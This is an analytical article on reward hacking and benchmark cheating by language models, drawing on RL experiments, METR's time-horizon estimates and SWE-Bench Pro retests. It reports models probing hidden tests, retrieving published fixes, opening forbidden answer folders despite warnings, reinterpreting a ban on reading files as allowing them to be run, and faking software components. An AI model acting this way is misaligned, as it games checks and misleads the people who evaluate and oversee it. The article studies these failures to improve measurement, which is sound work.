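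Helff and colleagues then tested whether the checker causes the shortcut. They started two runs from the same seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, taken from before its RL stage, and trained each for about 500 steps on the puzzles about trains. One run used the checker that compares labels, and the other used the checker that renames the trains first. They scored the answers from both runs with both checkers, with a maximum score of 10.

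In the run with the label checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in their checker, so this is good evidence that the weaker checker produced the shortcut, though from a single pair of runs.

A widening gap could mean that the model was getting worse at finding rules or only that it had stopped improving. Helff and colleagues report that the genuine score plateaued, so on average it did not fall. The loophole was open throughout, so, as in the Countdown experiments, the genuine score could have fallen even if the model had kept the skill. Since the score held steady, the shortcut seems to have spread mostly to puzzles the model was failing, although gains on some puzzles could have hidden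 losses on others.

This fits stalled improvement better than the loss of an existing capability. However, the 3.5-point gap is between two scores from the same run, so it doesn't measure how much improvement was missed, which would require comparing the two runs.

### How cheating blurs a measurement

Shortcuts can make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model so far. For example, some of its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

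METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Counting the four cheating attempts as failures gives a success rate of 30% and assumes the model would have failed all four tasks without the loophole. Discarding them gives 50% and assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on the other six. Counting them as successes gives 70% and assumes it would have solved all four. The second assumption is doubtful if models cheat more on harder tasks, as they did on the train puzzles.

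METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks. There were few of those to begin with, since according to The Decoder, a news site, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or longer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. METR itself judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

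### Closing the loophole and testing again

Retests replace those assumptions with measurements, and most published ones use SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks from public software projects. The projects' developers have already made the required changes, so a model with internet access or a project's full history can look up the solution.

Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a retest of Claude Opus 4.8 by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. With access to the project history and unrestricted internet, the model at its highest effort solved 87.1% of the tasks, but another model that audited its runs found that it had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. It therefore solved only about 32% of the tasks without retrieving the fix. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model solved 73.0%.

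Counting the retrieved solutions as failures would have understated the model's skill by about 41 points, and counting them as successes overstated it by 14. If the model solved the same tasks without looking up answers in both runs, then with the internet blocked it also solved about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had previously looked up. It could therefore have solved most of these tasks without the shortcut. The restricted score may be slightly low, because blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer might legitimately use.

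The drop varied widely between models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a related benchmark with more programming languages, the newer Opus 4.8 relied more on retrieval than Opus 4.6, losing 9.1 points compared with 0.3 when access was restricted. It still scored higher than Opus 4.6 under restricted access (82.0% against 76.1%).

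*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports a similar proportion. One leading model copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds.

Not all of the other 114 tasks show a missing skill. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks, some of which tested for behaviour that wasn't in the instructions. In one task, the instructions led models to report a program as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". A copied solution passes such a test even though an honest one fails, so a retest on faulty tasks can make a model look more dependent on the shortcut than it is. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after the repairs, with access only to its own model server.

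Even that figure may include solutions that a model memorized in training, as Qwen apparently did with MATH-500. The public solutions are older than the models, and blocking the internet can't prevent a model from recalling them.

On a harder task, closing the loophole had a larger effect. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) includes a task in which models reconstruct a file describing an industrial robot arm. Three models had passed by finding a description of the robot online. After the researchers blocked outside access, each model made three more attempts. Only one of the nine succeeded, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked out the geometry from the supplied shapes. So Fable 5 had at least some of the skill it had earlier bypassed. Three failures each are too few to show that the other two models lacked it.

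Retests are also reliable only if the loophole is fully closed. Luo, Luu and colleagues blocked one route to a hidden solution and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts the model found a copy of the withheld test elsewhere in the system. Dan and colleagues saw models make a fake software component when they could not download the real one. These answers passed the test in the model's own workspace but failed it in a clean copy of the workspace.

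The company Scale AI found that blocking access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15% on questions they could look up, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

### Telling the model not to use it

Varying the instructions is an easier test because the environment can stay the same. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder that a note described as administrative. Software recorded whenever a model opened the files. The study ran five models without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

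GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks when the prompt contained no warning. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general request to avoid unintended solutions, to 5.7% with a hint about leaked information, and to zero with an instruction not to read solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general request, and was still 16.3% when the prompt named the folder and told the model not to read its contents. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban on reading the files might not cover running them.

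GPT-5.6 Sol's use of this shortcut therefore depends heavily on the prompt. The published figures don't show whether it could solve the tasks without the shortcut, because they count how often models opened the answer files, not how many tasks they solved. Scoring the same runs for correct solutions would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many tasks when it stopped looking at the answers.

In the runs with only the general request, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of the model's work. Models violated the request more often on harder tasks, but many evidently did so before an honest attempt had failed. A model's use of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that it could not have completed the task without one.

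### Differences between models

Many of these reports also compare released models with each other, but these comparisons are much harder to interpret because the models differ in size, data and every stage of training. Luo, Luu and colleagues audited passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro. For Claude Fable 5, they confirmed cheating on 73% of the tasks they compared, and for its successor, Fable 5.1, on 11%. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. They don't attribute these drops to better training, because access to project histories and the internet may have differed between the evaluations.

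The audit also covered only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out of the calculation if the model stops cheating on it and then fails. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. Their removal accounts for only about 7 points of the fall in the rate. Fable 5.1 also passed 24 other tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, at least 20 of them without confirmed cheating. But Fable 5.1's success doesn't show that Fable 5 could have solved them without cheating.

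How often a model takes shortcuts varies with the task and the prompt. Luo, Luu and colleagues cite an earlier METR study in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the scoring code was visible in the first set. Jain found that models tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on their own benchmark and least often on another.

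Less evidence ties a shortcut specifically to RL. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant trained by RL that the survey calls its sibling. These rates don't measure how well either model could do the tasks without exploits. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), an article about another repaired version of the benchmark, reports that GLM-5.2's developer acknowledged that the model learned during RL to read protected files and probe hidden tests.

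Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a shortcut the company found while training its Laguna M.1 model. Over a weekend of RL, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 20% to roughly 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and staff found that the model was taking solutions from the project history. Unlike outside researchers, a developer in this position has saved copies of the model from before and after it learned the shortcut, and could compare them on the same tasks with the history removed.
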